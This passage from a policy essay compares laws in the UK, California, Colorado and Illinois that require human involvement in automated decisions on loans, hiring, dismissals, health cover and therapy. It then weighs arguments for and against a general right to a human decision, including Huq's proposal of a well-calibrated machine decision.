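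Ministers can also change what the test means in practice. Article 22D lets them make regulations declaring that a described type of case does, or does not, have meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. A minister could use this power to stop a notorious form of rubber-stamping from counting as meaningful involvement, or to let a common form count.

The government said the reform would let the economy and public services benefit from automation without losing safeguards. It argued that the old article allowed automated decisions in too few situations and left organisations unsure when they could use them. This argument is reasonable for decisions that people welcome. Article 22A covers any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, including a favourable one, and even an instant approval of the electrician's loan would have needed an exception under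 the old rules. The argument is weaker for refusals. Opponents of the bill accepted that a human in the loop would not solve every problem, but they said it was a safety net, and that the government's own benefits department cited human involvement as a safeguard when it used automation to look for fraud.

### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

Because the statute is so brief, organisations depend heavily on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO published a consultation draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, almost two months after the law took effect. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

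The draft gives "decision" the broad meaning of a conclusion that may influence what somebody does next or engage a person's rights. But the ICO excludes a system that only applies a rule a human has already set, because a system must evaluate or analyse personal information to take a decision. An online form that rejects every applicant without a driving licence therefore probably takes no decision of its own. The bank's cut-off score is also a rule that people set, but the bank could hardly rely on the same exclusion, because each applicant's score comes from evaluating that applicant.

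In its work on recruitment, the ICO asks whether someone with the skill, freedom and power to change the result has a real say in it before it takes effect. A company that offers a review only after rejecting an applicant has provided a safeguard, but its original decision is still solely automated, however good the review is.

Many organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. According to a legal commentary published by Chambers, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, and so did not see which safeguards they owed to applicants. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is across the country, but the finding is worrying because an applicant can hardly ask for a human review if even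 the employer thinks a human has already carried one out. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence, and concludes that existing law leaves people harmed by AI without reliable redress. Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises the committee's view that the new data protection rules need to be clearer and stronger, and that having a "human in the loop" is not enough to make human involvement meaningful.

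Crick (2026) writes in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee instead wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. This standard is more demanding than the ICO's. A loan officer with full authority to overrule a score may still read the file differently after seeing the score, so a strict reading of the committee's standard might require the officer to study the file first. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that judgement in the time available.

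The committee did not think better reviewers would be enough. It objected that companies which develop AI can pass liability to the often less powerful organisations that deploy it. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 formal recommendations, including a dedicated AI Bill, an independent regulator and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Unlike prior review of individual decisions, prior approval applies to the whole system. A regulator might stop a bank from using a defective scoring model at all, which would protect even applicants whose cases no human reviewed.

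These recommendations are not binding, but the government had two months to respond to them. The campaign group Privacy International reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline. The group and other organisations have written to the prime minister to complain.

### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more fully than the British Parliament has. Its regulations on automated decision-making, which took effect on 1 January 2026, cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses already using the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

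The regulations apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a human decision-maker who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. However, the definition sets no minimum time for the review. An employer could give a trained recruiter full authority and 300 applications to finish in a morning, but would then have to argue that the recruiter had really analysed each one.

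If the regulations do apply, the business must tell people in advance, explain the decision if they ask, and let them opt out of the automated process. The opt-out is unusual because it lets people refuse an automated decision before it is made. But a business does not have to offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably prefer to offer appeals, since with an opt-out they would have to keep a second, human process for everyone who chose it.

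Employers can also withhold the opt-out for certain hiring decisions if the system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, so an applicant may have neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The underlying privacy statute exempts much of the consumer data that banks hold, because a federal law on financial privacy already covers it. The privacy agency and the state attorney general enforce the rules, with penalties of roughly $2,700 for each violation and $8,000 for an intentional one. Individuals cannot sue over violations of these rules.

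### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's AI law, SB26-189, can apply even when a person makes the final decision, because it covers technology that materially influences the result. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, replacing a broad 2024 AI law that had not yet taken effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law omits the earlier law's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, and focuses on what companies must disclose.

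Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When a covered system contributes to a bad outcome for someone, such as a rejected job application, the deployer must describe the system's part in plain language within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The person can then ask for the data the system used, correct factual errors and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

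The legislature left the details to the attorney general. The hardest was how to tell whether a score had influenced a human who also considered other information. The attorney general's August draft offered two standards for when a human decision is independent. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), companies could meet the second more easily with their existing practices, which would keep more of their technology outside the law.

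The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes the central provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under Rule 6.2, the law presumes that a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or while deciding. The deployer must produce evidence to rebut the presumption.

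In a worked example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager simply goes by the ranking and offers the job to whoever comes first, with no other review, the employer cannot rebut it.

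To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that:

- the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output;
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- they had the authority and the subject-matter expertise for their own review;
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

This comes closer to a full account of meaningful involvement than California's privacy rules do, because it includes time. It also makes written policies less useful, since an employer whose policy promises careful review would need to show what its managers actually looked at. Records showing 40 seconds spent on each application would be hard to explain. A decision against the output is evidence that managers felt free to disagree, though not that they were right to. Staney, who writes about recruitment, doubts that many hiring teams could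 prove any of this today.

The presumption determines only whether the law covers the system, not whether the employer discriminated or chose badly. An employer that rebuts it does not have to give the rejected candidate a human review under this law, just as a genuine review by a loan officer takes a case outside Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. If the presumption stands and the candidate asks for a review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist. That ban should keep the review separate from the original decision, but it may also stop a reviewer from using a harmless tool to summarise a long file.

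Nobody is enforcing the law yet. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. The National Law Review reports that the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law and that a federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April. It considers many of xAI's claims moot now that Colorado has dropped the duties on algorithmic discrimination. But Staney reports that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge's decision, and as of 3 December the adopted rules still weren't final.

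### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not discipline or fire someone by relying solely on an automated system. If the employer "primarily relies" on one, a human must corroborate the system's output before the employer acts on it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that the law covers far more than products sold as AI, including statistical and data-analysis tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation.

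The words "primarily relies" may cause trouble. They also appeared in SB 7, the previous year's bill, and the employment law firm Fisher Phillips found no clear guidance there on the difference between relying on a system solely and relying on it primarily. The line between primary and lesser reliance is equally unclear, since an employer that treats a productivity score as one factor among several can argue that it did not primarily rely on the score and that nobody had to corroborate anything.

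The reviewer checks the output against evidence. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), another employment law firm, that evidence can be the data used to produce the output or other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

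The reviewer's choice of evidence could decide the case. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer because her scanner sat idle for 50 minutes. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find 50 idle minutes, so the output will look correct. One who talks to her shift supervisor may learn that the conveyor had jammed. CDF's description suggests that checking the log would satisfy the law, at least if nothing in it looked wrong, so corroboration may often mean only confirming that the output matches the system's own data. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version required more of the reviewer, who had to conduct "an independent investigation".

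SmarterArticles compares the new duty with Amazon's old practice in Baltimore. In 2018 an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity, without input from supervisors. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time staff and fired roughly 300 for inefficiency in about a year. These figures don't show how many dismissals were mistaken or how often a supervisor stepped in. SB 947 would at least require a person to review each dismissal that rested mainly on the system before it took effect, whereas previously it was enough that a supervisor could override the system, even if none did.

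After the decision, the worker must receive a written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated its output. The notice must also name a contact and state that the worker can ask for a description of the data used. An earlier version, which Mondaq summarises, would also have required the notice to name the product and its vendor and to describe the reviewer's evidence. That would have been far more useful to the packer because it would have shown that the reviewer had only read the log.

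The penalty is $500 per violation, and only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it; workers can't sue under the Act. For a large employer, $500 may well be less than a thorough investigation costs, so the law's effect will depend on whether officials pursue patterns of dismissals.

These limits partly reflect Newsom's veto of SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He complained of "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even harmless tools. According to the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, SB 7 would have required employers to list their automated systems, notify workers within 30 days of introducing one and tell job applicants if a system would be used in hiring. The bill had already lost a right of appeal before it reached the governor. Fisher Phillips (2026) explains that SB 947 dropped the advance notice and requires notice only after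 an employer has used a system against someone. As introduced by the senator behind both bills, SB 947 also banned tools that try to predict employees' future behaviour. According to SmarterArticles, the signed version has a narrower ban on predicting which workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it.

### Health cover and therapy

California and Illinois have gone further in health care by requiring a licensed professional for certain tasks. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when a health insurer uses AI or other software to assess whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation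 and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

The software must also take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not base its conclusion solely on group data. If an algorithm finds that most patients leave a rehabilitation clinic after 16 days, for example, an insurer may not stop paying on day 17 solely because of that average. A professional must first review the case of a patient who still cannot climb stairs. Few patients appeal denials, so requiring this review before any denial also protects those who wouldn't appeal.

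SB 1120 sensibly lets insurers automate approvals, since a quick approval rarely harms the patient and gives professionals more time to review requests that might be denied. But the statute sets no minimum review time, so a physician who signs hundreds of denials a day could claim to have considered every record. California's health-insurance regulators can inspect the software and penalise insurers. They have no such power over employers that pay for their workers' health care directly, because federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

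Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's written consent, for tasks such as transcribing and analysing recorded sessions. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic communication with clients or detect their emotions. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

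Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. This leaves it unclear how the law applies to general-purpose chatbots, which nobody markets as therapists but millions of people talk to about their troubles. The state can easily act against a company that advertises an "AI therapist", but it would have a harder case against one whose ordinary chatbot replies to a sad message, even if the conversation is much the same.

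### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | When a person takes part | Test of adequacy | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After the decision, if the person affected asks | "Meaningful" is undefined; the extent of profiling must count | ICO fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; individuals can claim compensation |
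| California privacy rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | Instead of the machine after an opt-out, or afterwards on appeal; some hiring decisions have neither | Knowledge to interpret the output, review of relevant information, authority to change the decision | Privacy agency and attorney general; no private lawsuits |
| Colorado SB26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision; the law presumes this if the decision-maker saw the score | After an adverse outcome, on request | To rebut the presumption: evidence of independent review, time, authority and expertise. In a review on request: no help from AI | Attorney general only, with 60 days to cure; currently suspended |
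| California SB 947 | An employer primarily relies on a system to discipline or fire | Before the employer acts | The reviewer corroborates the output with its underlying data or other evidence | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors; $500 per violation; no private lawsuits |
| California SB 1120 | A health insurer uses software to assess medical necessity | Before any denial, delay or change of care | A competent licensed professional considers the individual patient's case | State health-insurance regulators |
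| Illinois therapy law | Anyone offers therapy, or a therapist uses AI | Throughout the therapy, and before a client receives an AI-drafted treatment plan | A licensed professional conducts the therapy and approves the plan | State licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation |

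## The case for requiring a person

People who want the law to require a human give at least five reasons: the dignity of the person affected, the chance to contest a decision, reciprocity between those who judge and those they judge, the unusual cases that a system handles badly, and limits on the power of large organisations. Campaigners often treat these as a single argument, although they support different duties and only some would still apply if AI systems made fewer mistakes than people. Many supporters add that somebody must answer for a wrong decision, but whether a human reviewer helps with that depends largely on liability rules.

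### Who asks for it

Europe's data protection authorities are among the firmest supporters of requiring a person. When the Dutch authority fined Uber, it said that a computer should not decide alone if the consequences are so serious, according to TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, have also asked lawmakers to keep Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). However, a checklist from the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses.

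Digital rights groups are less willing to compromise. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EDRi network urged lawmakers to reject the whole reform, even though the Council's first draft had left Article 22 alone. Writing for Liberties, another digital rights group, Naranjo and Day warn in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights* (2026) that a weaker Article 22 would let public bodies and employers automate more decisions about welfare and job applications. They also object that the AI Omnibus weakened the duty to give staff a basic understanding of AI. They consider this an erosion of human oversight, which is reasonable, since people can't supervise a system they don't understand.

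Trade unions want a person to decide before an employer punishes a worker, and they want workers to have the data they need to object. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, which state senator Jerry McNerney wrote, as SmarterArticles notes. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes a companion law that keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings. Governor Newsom had also recently signed laws that stop California State University from replacing faculty with AI and require public school employees to be human. Unions have an interest in these rules, because requiring a person to decide also keeps a person employed. Their arguments may still be right, but a rule that protects jobs won't necessarily protect the people affected by the decisions.

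### Dignity

According to the argument from dignity, a bank owes it to our electrician to treat her as a particular person with her own history and reasons. That requires someone to understand who she is and what the decision will mean for her. A credit-scoring system understands neither. It refuses her because people with similar data often failed to repay. The bank should therefore not make a serious decision about her unless a person has considered her case.

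On this view, the refusal wrongs her even if she really would have defaulted, just as a court would wrong a guilty man by convicting him without a hearing. So the argument doesn't depend on how many mistakes the system makes. In its full form, it supports human review before a refusal, because a later review comes too late to stop a machine from deciding her case. A more modest form requires only that she can get a hearing from a person, which review on request can provide. Rubber-stamping satisfies neither form, because an officer who clicks through 200 files a day doesn't recognise any of the people in them.

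However, hardly anyone feels degraded when a machine *approves* their loan. If serious decisions always required human recognition, an instant approval would be as insulting as an instant refusal. Defenders can answer that a refusal takes away an opportunity, so the bank owes rejected applicants a justification that it doesn't owe successful ones. That is plausible, but it makes the argument more about justification than recognition. The argument also applies beyond AI. Insurance clerks read premiums off tables of age and occupation long before computers, and a consistent defender has to say either that this was undignified too or that the clerk's presence somehow made it acceptable.

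The argument for requiring a person is usually weak for low-stakes services. An online shop that automatically rejects a discount code, for example, decides little of importance about the customer. But money is a poor measure of what is at stake. A widower who has to explain his wife's death to a chatbot three times to close her phone account has a decent claim to speak to a human being, even if the account is worth only €15 a month.

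### Contestability

A right to challenge a decision is worth little unless somebody listens to the reasons and can change the result. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, made the fullest legal case for such a right. Most US proposals at the time focused on regulating whole systems through measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban also wanted an individual right, modelled on due process, the American constitutional tradition that requires the state to give people notice and a hearing before taking away their liberty or property. They saw merit in extending the right to decisions by private companies.

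The argument for requiring a person is that anyone subject to a serious decision should be able to contest it. To do so, they must be able to give reasons that the original process did not consider, to somebody with the authority to act on them. A scoring system that recalculates from the same data will only produce the same score, so the organisation must provide a person who can hear the challenge and reverse the decision.

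Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether the law sets precise rules or a general standard, and by whether it mainly prescribes a procedure or also gives people substantive rights. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions but specifies little about how, while the US Fair Credit Billing Act, another of their examples, sets deadlines for card companies to deal with disputed charges. The second distinction matters even more to the electrician. With a purely procedural right, she could send proof of her parental leave and receive a reply that simply confirms the refusal. A substantive right might oblige the bank to stop counting the leave against her.

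Her challenge could also help other people. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a dispute over one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. If the bank examines the seven-month gap, it may find that it has been misreading the accounts of every self-employed parent who took leave. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems, which would spare each parent from discovering the problem alone.

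Contestability mainly supports review on request and a right to the information a challenger needs, which is why unions care so much about access to data. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute. Its two researchers took four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or successful claims and asked how each would have gone under the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR. In one, Uber drivers had used their access rights to obtain data about how the platform matched, priced and rated them. Under the proposal, a platform could resist such a request by arguing that the drivers were seeking evidence for an employment dispute rather than trying to protect their data. One of the researchers, Aida Ponce Del Castillo, warned that workers whose employers had illegally spied on them might be unable to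 prove it.

The study comes from the unions' side and can only estimate what courts would do. But according to Cuatrecasas, the EDPB and EDPS also think that a request should not count as abusive merely because someone makes it for a purpose other than data protection.

The argument would hold even if the system were much more accurate than a loan officer. A system that gets one decision in a thousand wrong still makes 10,000 errors in ten million decisions, and the people affected need a way to get them corrected. The argument also applies to minor services. If a phone company overcharges a customer by €12, the customer should be able to get the money back.

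A customer disputing a charge may not need a person to refund it. AI systems can now read a letter and its attachments, and a company can let them issue refunds or reverse refusals. If a system does this reliably, the customer can contest the charge successfully without any human taking part. The case for requiring a person is stronger when someone disputes the rule itself. For example, an electrician might argue that her bank shouldn't count parental leave against anybody. An AI system could understand her point, but someone at the bank would have to decide whether to change the policy.

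### Reciprocity

People often defend human judgement by saying that humans catch errors that machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) find this argument plausible for now, but expect it to "wear thin" as technology improves. They therefore look for a defence of human judgement that doesn't depend on machines being worse.

They base the case for requiring a person on democratic equality. Citizens of a democracy govern themselves, so those who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions, and should in some meaningful sense be able to swap places with the people they decide about. They call this *role-reversibility*, and write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a stranger of theft could one day be tried by other strangers. A machine never could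 be, so they conclude that it should not judge.

Swapping places may matter in itself, or only because it makes jurors more careful, in which case a machine might supply that care in some other way. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, answer that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A programmer could tell a sentencing system to take a year off every first offender's sentence, but that would be a milder rule. Mercy seems to need a judge who could justly impose the full sentence and chooses not to. This is a good answer for criminal courts, although judges may find it easier to show mercy to people who remind them of themselves.

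Gains in machine accuracy weaken this argument least, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson designed it to hold even against a machine that is better in every measurable way. It supports the strongest form of prior review, in which a person makes the decision rather than confirming one. But it is hard to extend to commercial services, because they developed it for the criminal jury, where citizens judge one another. A loan officer decides because a bank pays her to, and a person reviewing drivers' cases for Uber may never have driven for a living. The argument applies better to a welfare office, which acts in the name of citizens who might one day need its help. It hardly applies to low-stakes services such as parcel complaints, because handling them is not an exercise of self-government.

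Another version of the reciprocity argument concerns who escapes automation. Levesque (2024) uses the phrase "analog privilege" for the human treatment that elites receive while automated systems handle everyone else. In content moderation, for instance, most users get an automated guess, while a select few get human review. This violates reciprocity because the people with the most influence over such systems are never subject to them. However, a company could remove the unfairness by putting its executives and celebrities through the same automated process as everyone else, with no human reviewer for anybody. This kind of reciprocity therefore supports equal treatment more than it supports a duty to involve a human.

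### The atypical case

Every rule based on data gets some people wrong. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) notes that an organisation could have chosen many different rules for the same task, each with its own exceptions. An applicant might get a loan under one bank's model and not under another's. Usually nobody can identify the exceptions in advance, because an organisation that could do so would correct the rule. The paper concludes that people have a right to be an exception, so a decision-maker must take appropriate care to rule out that someone is an exception before applying the rule to them.

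*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* treats giving the model more information about each person as a good first step but not a complete remedy, since most models have fixed inputs and cannot use a fact that was missing from their training data. If the bank's model has no field for parental leave, it can't take the electrician's leave into account. A person can ask about the gap and understand why the answer matters, even if no earlier applicant gave the same one. On this argument, organisations should keep a person available for cases that the system's designers did not foresee.

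EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the belief that a system will notice such cases and pass them on among organisations' flawed assumptions. A system may fail to detect that it can't handle a case, and even one that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody gave it a way to hand the case over. The EDPS would like a welfare system, for example, to alert an official when someone's income records conflict with what they declared, or when there are signs of hardship that no document proves. Such alerts would help claimants whose files look strange, but not the electrician, whose file looks like that of an ordinary failing business. She is the one who knows what is unusual about her case, so she also needs the right to request a review and add new facts.

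Reviewing every file in advance would be a wasteful way to find a few exceptions. The argument also applies rather well to low-stakes services. A caller whose problem doesn't match any option on a telephone menu is an atypical case, and access to a person may be the only thing that helps.

An overall error rate can hide how often a system makes mistakes about these people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 500 of whom have unusual income records. Loan officers wrongly refuse 8% of each group, so they make 800 mistakes, 40 of them about unusual applicants. A new system wrongly refuses only 500 people, but 200 of them are unusual applicants. The bank could truthfully advertise far fewer errors even though the error rate for people like the electrician had risen from 8% to 40%. The argument fails if the system also handles unusual cases better than people do. Loan officers can handle them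 badly too, and a common reason they refuse an application is that they have never seen one like it. Of the five arguments, this one depends most on evidence, and it is essentially the one that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect to weaken with time.

### Limits on power

On this argument, the slowness of human review is part of its benefit, though for most purposes it is a drawback. An organisation that wants to act against thousands of people normally needs many employees to help. The work takes time, and any of them can object, delay, resign or talk to a journalist. Automation removes both the delay and the people who might refuse. The law should therefore keep a human step in decisions that take something away from people, especially when an organisation makes many such decisions at once.

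Suppose a benefits office decides to stop 40,000 payments on suspicion of fraud. Software can do it in minutes. If an official had to spend 15 minutes on each file, the work would take 10,000 hours, or a month for more than 60 full-time staff. Long before they finished, the first families would have complained, and some of the officials would probably have noticed that the rule was flagging honest people.

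A human step is useless for this purpose if the human can't overrule the system. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm in 2020 to adjust school-leavers' grades according to their schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS adds that even staff with formal power may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. The Platform Work Directive directly addresses this problem by banning the punishment of staff who override a system, and supporters of this argument should want the same ban in every law that requires human involvement.

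The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, complicates the argument for requiring a person. Naranjo and Day mention it as a warning about automated decisions, and it shows how much damage a state can do when it treats large numbers of people as suspects. But officials handled many of the files themselves, and the injustice still went on for years. Employees who can refuse to take part often don't, particularly when each sees only a small part of what is happening.

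Prior review fits this argument best because it requires many people to cooperate. Supervision is cheaper because one analyst can halt all 40,000 decisions at once, but one analyst is easier to pressure or replace than 60 officials. The combined effect of the decisions matters more here than the stakes for each person. A single €30 parking fine is trivial, but automatically fining every driver who overstays by one minute gives a city a power that no force of traffic wardens ever had.

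Greater accuracy doesn't remove the concern and may sharpen it, because a perfectly accurate system would enforce a cruel rule without missing anyone. But delay holds up good decisions just as effectively. If an office needs an official's signature before it can pay benefits, people will go without money they are owed while they wait. This is a reason to require the human step for refusals and penalties but let machines grant approvals without delay, as California's SB 1120 already does for health cover.

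### Human bias and opacity

All five arguments face the objection that human officials are no better than automated systems. A loan officer may dislike the electrician's accent, may be tired, and may not know why he turned her down. If she can't inspect his mind either, it isn't obvious how having him there helps her. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, many legal scholars now see automation as an ideal, in large part because human institutions are biased and arbitrary.

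Supporters mostly accept the facts but dispute what follows from them. A person who decides can at least be made to answer questions. The electrician can ask the officer for his reasons, complain to his manager, and in a discrimination case have her lawyer cross-examine him. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* describes a legal system that grew up around human decisions and so doesn't always protect people subject to data-driven ones. Supporters also point to scale. A prejudiced officer harms the applicants who reach his desk, and the electrician can try another bank. If most lenders buy the same score, a fault in it will affect her application at every one of them.

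The point about questioning holds as long as organisations actually make their staff answer. On scale, a single fault in a widely used model does more harm than one bad officer, but it is also easier to find and repair. A tester can run the model twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the result differs, but this test wouldn't work on an officer who remembers the first application.

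Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply differently, because they never claimed that people decide better than machines. In their view, bias is a reason to improve juries rather than replace them, just as a foolish electorate is no reason to stop holding elections. This argument works if judging one another is part of self-government, but it gives little reason to require a person in a bank's decisions about its customers.

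The EDPS concedes the most, warning that adding a human doesn't in itself produce better outcomes and that combining people with machines can bring out the weaknesses of both. When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding alone and to provide effective oversight accordingly. It still calls for a person, but whether that person's involvement is enough depends on what they do. Some legal scholars go further and would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

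## The case against a general requirement

Most opponents of a general requirement would agree that the bank made a serious mistake when it refused the electrician. They object to a law that requires human involvement as the remedy. In the strongest version of their view, the law should set standards for results and let each organisation decide where to use people to meet them. A regulator could limit the share of creditworthy applicants whom a bank may refuse, apply the same limit to groups such as self-employed parents, and set a deadline for correcting mistakes. The bank would then employ loan officers wherever they improved its decisions. If a second automated check caught more errors than an officer, the electrician would be better off with the check.

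### Huq's argument

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) examines the usual grounds for a right to a human decision, finds each inadequate, and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Huq first notes that every machine decision involves some human judgement, because people choose the system's data, target and cut-off. The right must therefore require a person to act after the system has classified somebody. The paper deals only with governments, partly because they can take away people's liberty or basic income, and the case for the right should be strongest there.

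Huq points out that US courts promise a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level, not a correct decision. Machines will often make fewer errors than people when a prediction can draw on plenty of past data. One study of domestic-violence cases estimated that the share of released defendants who reoffend could fall from 20% to 10% if a model's forecasts replaced judges' decisions. Huq is more worried about errors that fall mainly on one race or sex, but human decisions can be skewed in the same way and contain more errors overall.

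Some people want to take part in decisions about them even if doing so won't change the outcome. Huq doubts that meeting an official satisfies this wish, because the official may rank a claimant within minutes and may dislike her. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez value human judges' ability to show mercy, but Huq answers that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it can't support a right to a human decision. That leaves the wish to deal with a person, which may fade as machines become familiar. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually call for governments to use AI to make decisions. Huq admits to having no complete answer to those who think a state is legitimate only if citizens personally take part in its decisions about them.

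Huq responds at greater length to the argument that people know things about themselves that a system doesn't. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was denied housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and nobody discovered the error until "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. Huq replies that a right to review should be judged by all the decisions it changes, including those it makes worse. Reviewers make new mistakes, and people whom the system rightly refused will appeal too. Huq calls these people the Elizabeth Taylors and doubts that a reviewer can easily tell them from the Catherines. Money and education may also be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents who persuade human reviewers to raise low grades that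 their children deserved.

Huq adds that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, so an applicant's new reasons would make no difference. That argument doesn't cover someone like Taylor, whose problem was a mistake in the check itself. Huq's argument is stronger when a model lacks a relevant fact, because the agency should then repair the model for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time. But the electrician needs her van this month and can't wait for that repair, and Huq allows that individual reviews might help diagnose faults in a system.

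Other defenders of the right argue that the state owes people reasons and individual treatment. Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons, and that designers build reasons into a system before it is applied to anyone. Huq also sees nothing wrong with predictions based on groups, since vaccination rules rest on them too. But Huq concedes that the objection has more force when a decision blames someone for a past act. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Someone who looks at it has evidence about the screen at that moment, while someone who only knows the odds is guessing, however good the odds are. Punishing people on the odds also gives them less reason to behave well, because their own conduct barely affects the outcome. Huq thinks this concession matters little for most government systems, which make predictions. It matters a good deal for Uber's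 suspensions over suspected fraud, which concerned what drivers had already done.

Finally, Huq accepts that a human step can usefully slow an organisation down, for example in the use of lethal drones, but argues that individuals who invoke their rights one by one seldom restrain a powerful institution, as decades of procedural rights in US criminal justice suggest. This is a fair criticism of review on request. It has less force against prior review, which slows a benefits office down whether or not a claimant invokes a right.

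Huq would let people challenge the quality of the system in court. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq argues that governments shouldn't use a machine if they lack good data or a measurable target, or if the decision involves a moral judgement. Huq offers the proposal tentatively and leaves its enforcement to a companion article.

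The standard might not help the electrician. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens on average. If a bank gives 100 applicants a 30% risk of default and 30 of them default, the score is perfectly calibrated, but she could be one of the 70 who would have repaid. A test based on industry standards wouldn't help her either if every lender misread parental leave in the same way.

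### Consistency

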